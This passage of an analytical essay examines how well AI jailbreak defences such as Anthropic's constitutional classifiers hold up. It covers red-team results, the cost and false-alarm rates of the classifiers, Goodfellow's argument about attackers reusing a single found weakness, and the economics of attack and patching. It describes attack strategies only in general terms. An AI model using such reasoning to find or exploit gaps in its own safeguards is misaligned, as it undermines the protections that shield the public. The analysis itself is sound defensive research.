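The final version had the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single weakness found in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. If the final version were as vulnerable as the previous one, attackers would be expected to find about 3 of the two versions' 14 known weaknesses in it, but they would still find one or none by chance about 15 per cent of the time. The versions also protected different Claude models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards partway through the series.

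Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two designs, but experts outside the programme found some for the third design, using automated tools and substantial effort. If participants in such a programme find no universal jailbreak, that gives some idea of how hard one is to find, but does not show that none exists.

Successful attackers may also get worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 and gave it a difficult science test. Its score fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent with one jailbreak and 49 per cent with the other. They expect attackers to find methods that lower the model's performance less.

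The defence now takes much less computation to run. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation added 23.7 per cent to the computation required, while the latest adds about 1 per cent. It also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. Most of that fall came before the latest design, since Cunningham and colleagues found that the previous generation refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic.

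For Fable 5, Anthropic accepted many more false alarms. Its classifiers pass suspicious requests to a less capable model in just under 5 per cent of sessions. That figure is not directly comparable with 0.05 per cent, because it counts whole sessions and the classifiers cover most of biology and cybersecurity. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours produced two jailbreaks that worked only on particular simple tasks, and no universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test before launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, and no jailbreak of critical severity.

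### Reusing one weakness

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, argued that no model that stays the same after release can be secure unless it makes no mistakes at all. An attacker can try ordinary inputs until one fools the model and then repeat that input for ever. If the model errs on a share r of inputs, the attacker needs 1/r attempts on average to find a mistake. Out of m inputs in total, the share that the model gets wrong is then

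(m − 1/r) / m.

An image classifier that is 98 per cent accurate has r = 0.02. An attacker with 10,000 attempts would need about 50 to find a mistake and could repeat it for the other 9,950, making the classifier wrong 99.5 per cent of the time. To keep the error rate under attack to 5 per cent, the classifier could make only about one mistake per 10,000 ordinary inputs. Even then, the error rate under attack approaches 100 per cent if the attacker can continue indefinitely. Adding randomness to a fixed model does not solve this, because the attacker can look for an input that fools it more than half the time. Goodfellow concluded that models need to keep changing after release.

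The argument applies fully to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because developers can't patch the copies that other people hold. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change its safeguards, as Anthropic did within three weeks of the Amazon report. A weakness in such a system may therefore not last.

That limit makes the cost of finding a weakness important. Suppose finding one costs C, each use of it is worth v to the attacker, and the company blocks it after n uses. The attack pays only if nv exceeds C. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. If each use were worth $10, an attacker who spent that much would need 1,400 uses to break even, and would lose money if the company blocked the attack after 1,000. In Goodfellow's argument n has no limit,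 so any cost is eventually worth paying. If n is limited, attackers and defenders could keep changing their methods without ever reaching an equilibrium, and most attacks could still be unprofitable. Anthropic describes a similar aim for Fable 5, which is to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

Goodfellow also acknowledges that a low error rate deters attackers when failure is risky. Someone who has to test disguises against a face-recognition system in front of a guard, for example, risks arrest with every failure. A low error rate deters attackers much less when they can test inputs anonymously or on their own copy of the system.

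Delaying a jailbreak can also prevent harm permanently if the safeguard holds until people have fixed the vulnerable software. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. Such a jailbreak would have been dangerous in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw. Today it would score zero on Anthropic's draft severity scale, because every scanner detects the flaw.

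But the effort needed to find a jailbreak can fall quickly. Once somebody publishes one, the next attacker only needs to copy it, and automation can replace much of the human work. Attackers can also choose the least protected model that is good enough for their purpose. In FAR.AI's test, the cost of breaking the four models varied more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that several less capable models could also identify the software flaws in Amazon's report.

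The Institute cites estimates that the best open-weight models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. For any given capability, a company may therefore make attackers' work harder for only about that long, unless open-weight models also become harder to misuse. Those months can still be valuable if people use them to fix software or prepare in other ways.

### Counting the attackers

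Fitting the predator-prey equations would require data on both the number of attackers and the strength of the defences over time. No such series has turned up for language models. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the number of attempts fell from 695,000 on the previous generation to 198,000 on the final version. Anthropic recruited and paid these attackers, and the designs received different amounts of testing, so the fall doesn't show that attackers become fewer as defences improve.

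Counting public claims of jailbreaks is no more reliable. Kovacs reports in the trade publication SecurityWeek that Anthropic disputed a researcher's claim to have broken Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that some of the published outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

It is therefore unknown whether the number of attackers falls when defences improve. People who attack for profit might give up as costs rise, but a contest with a harder target and a larger reward could attract more entrants. Spammers responded to better filters by sending more spam. AI companies could count the accounts that repeatedly trigger their safeguards each month, but a single company could not tell from its count whether attackers had given up or moved to a less protected model.
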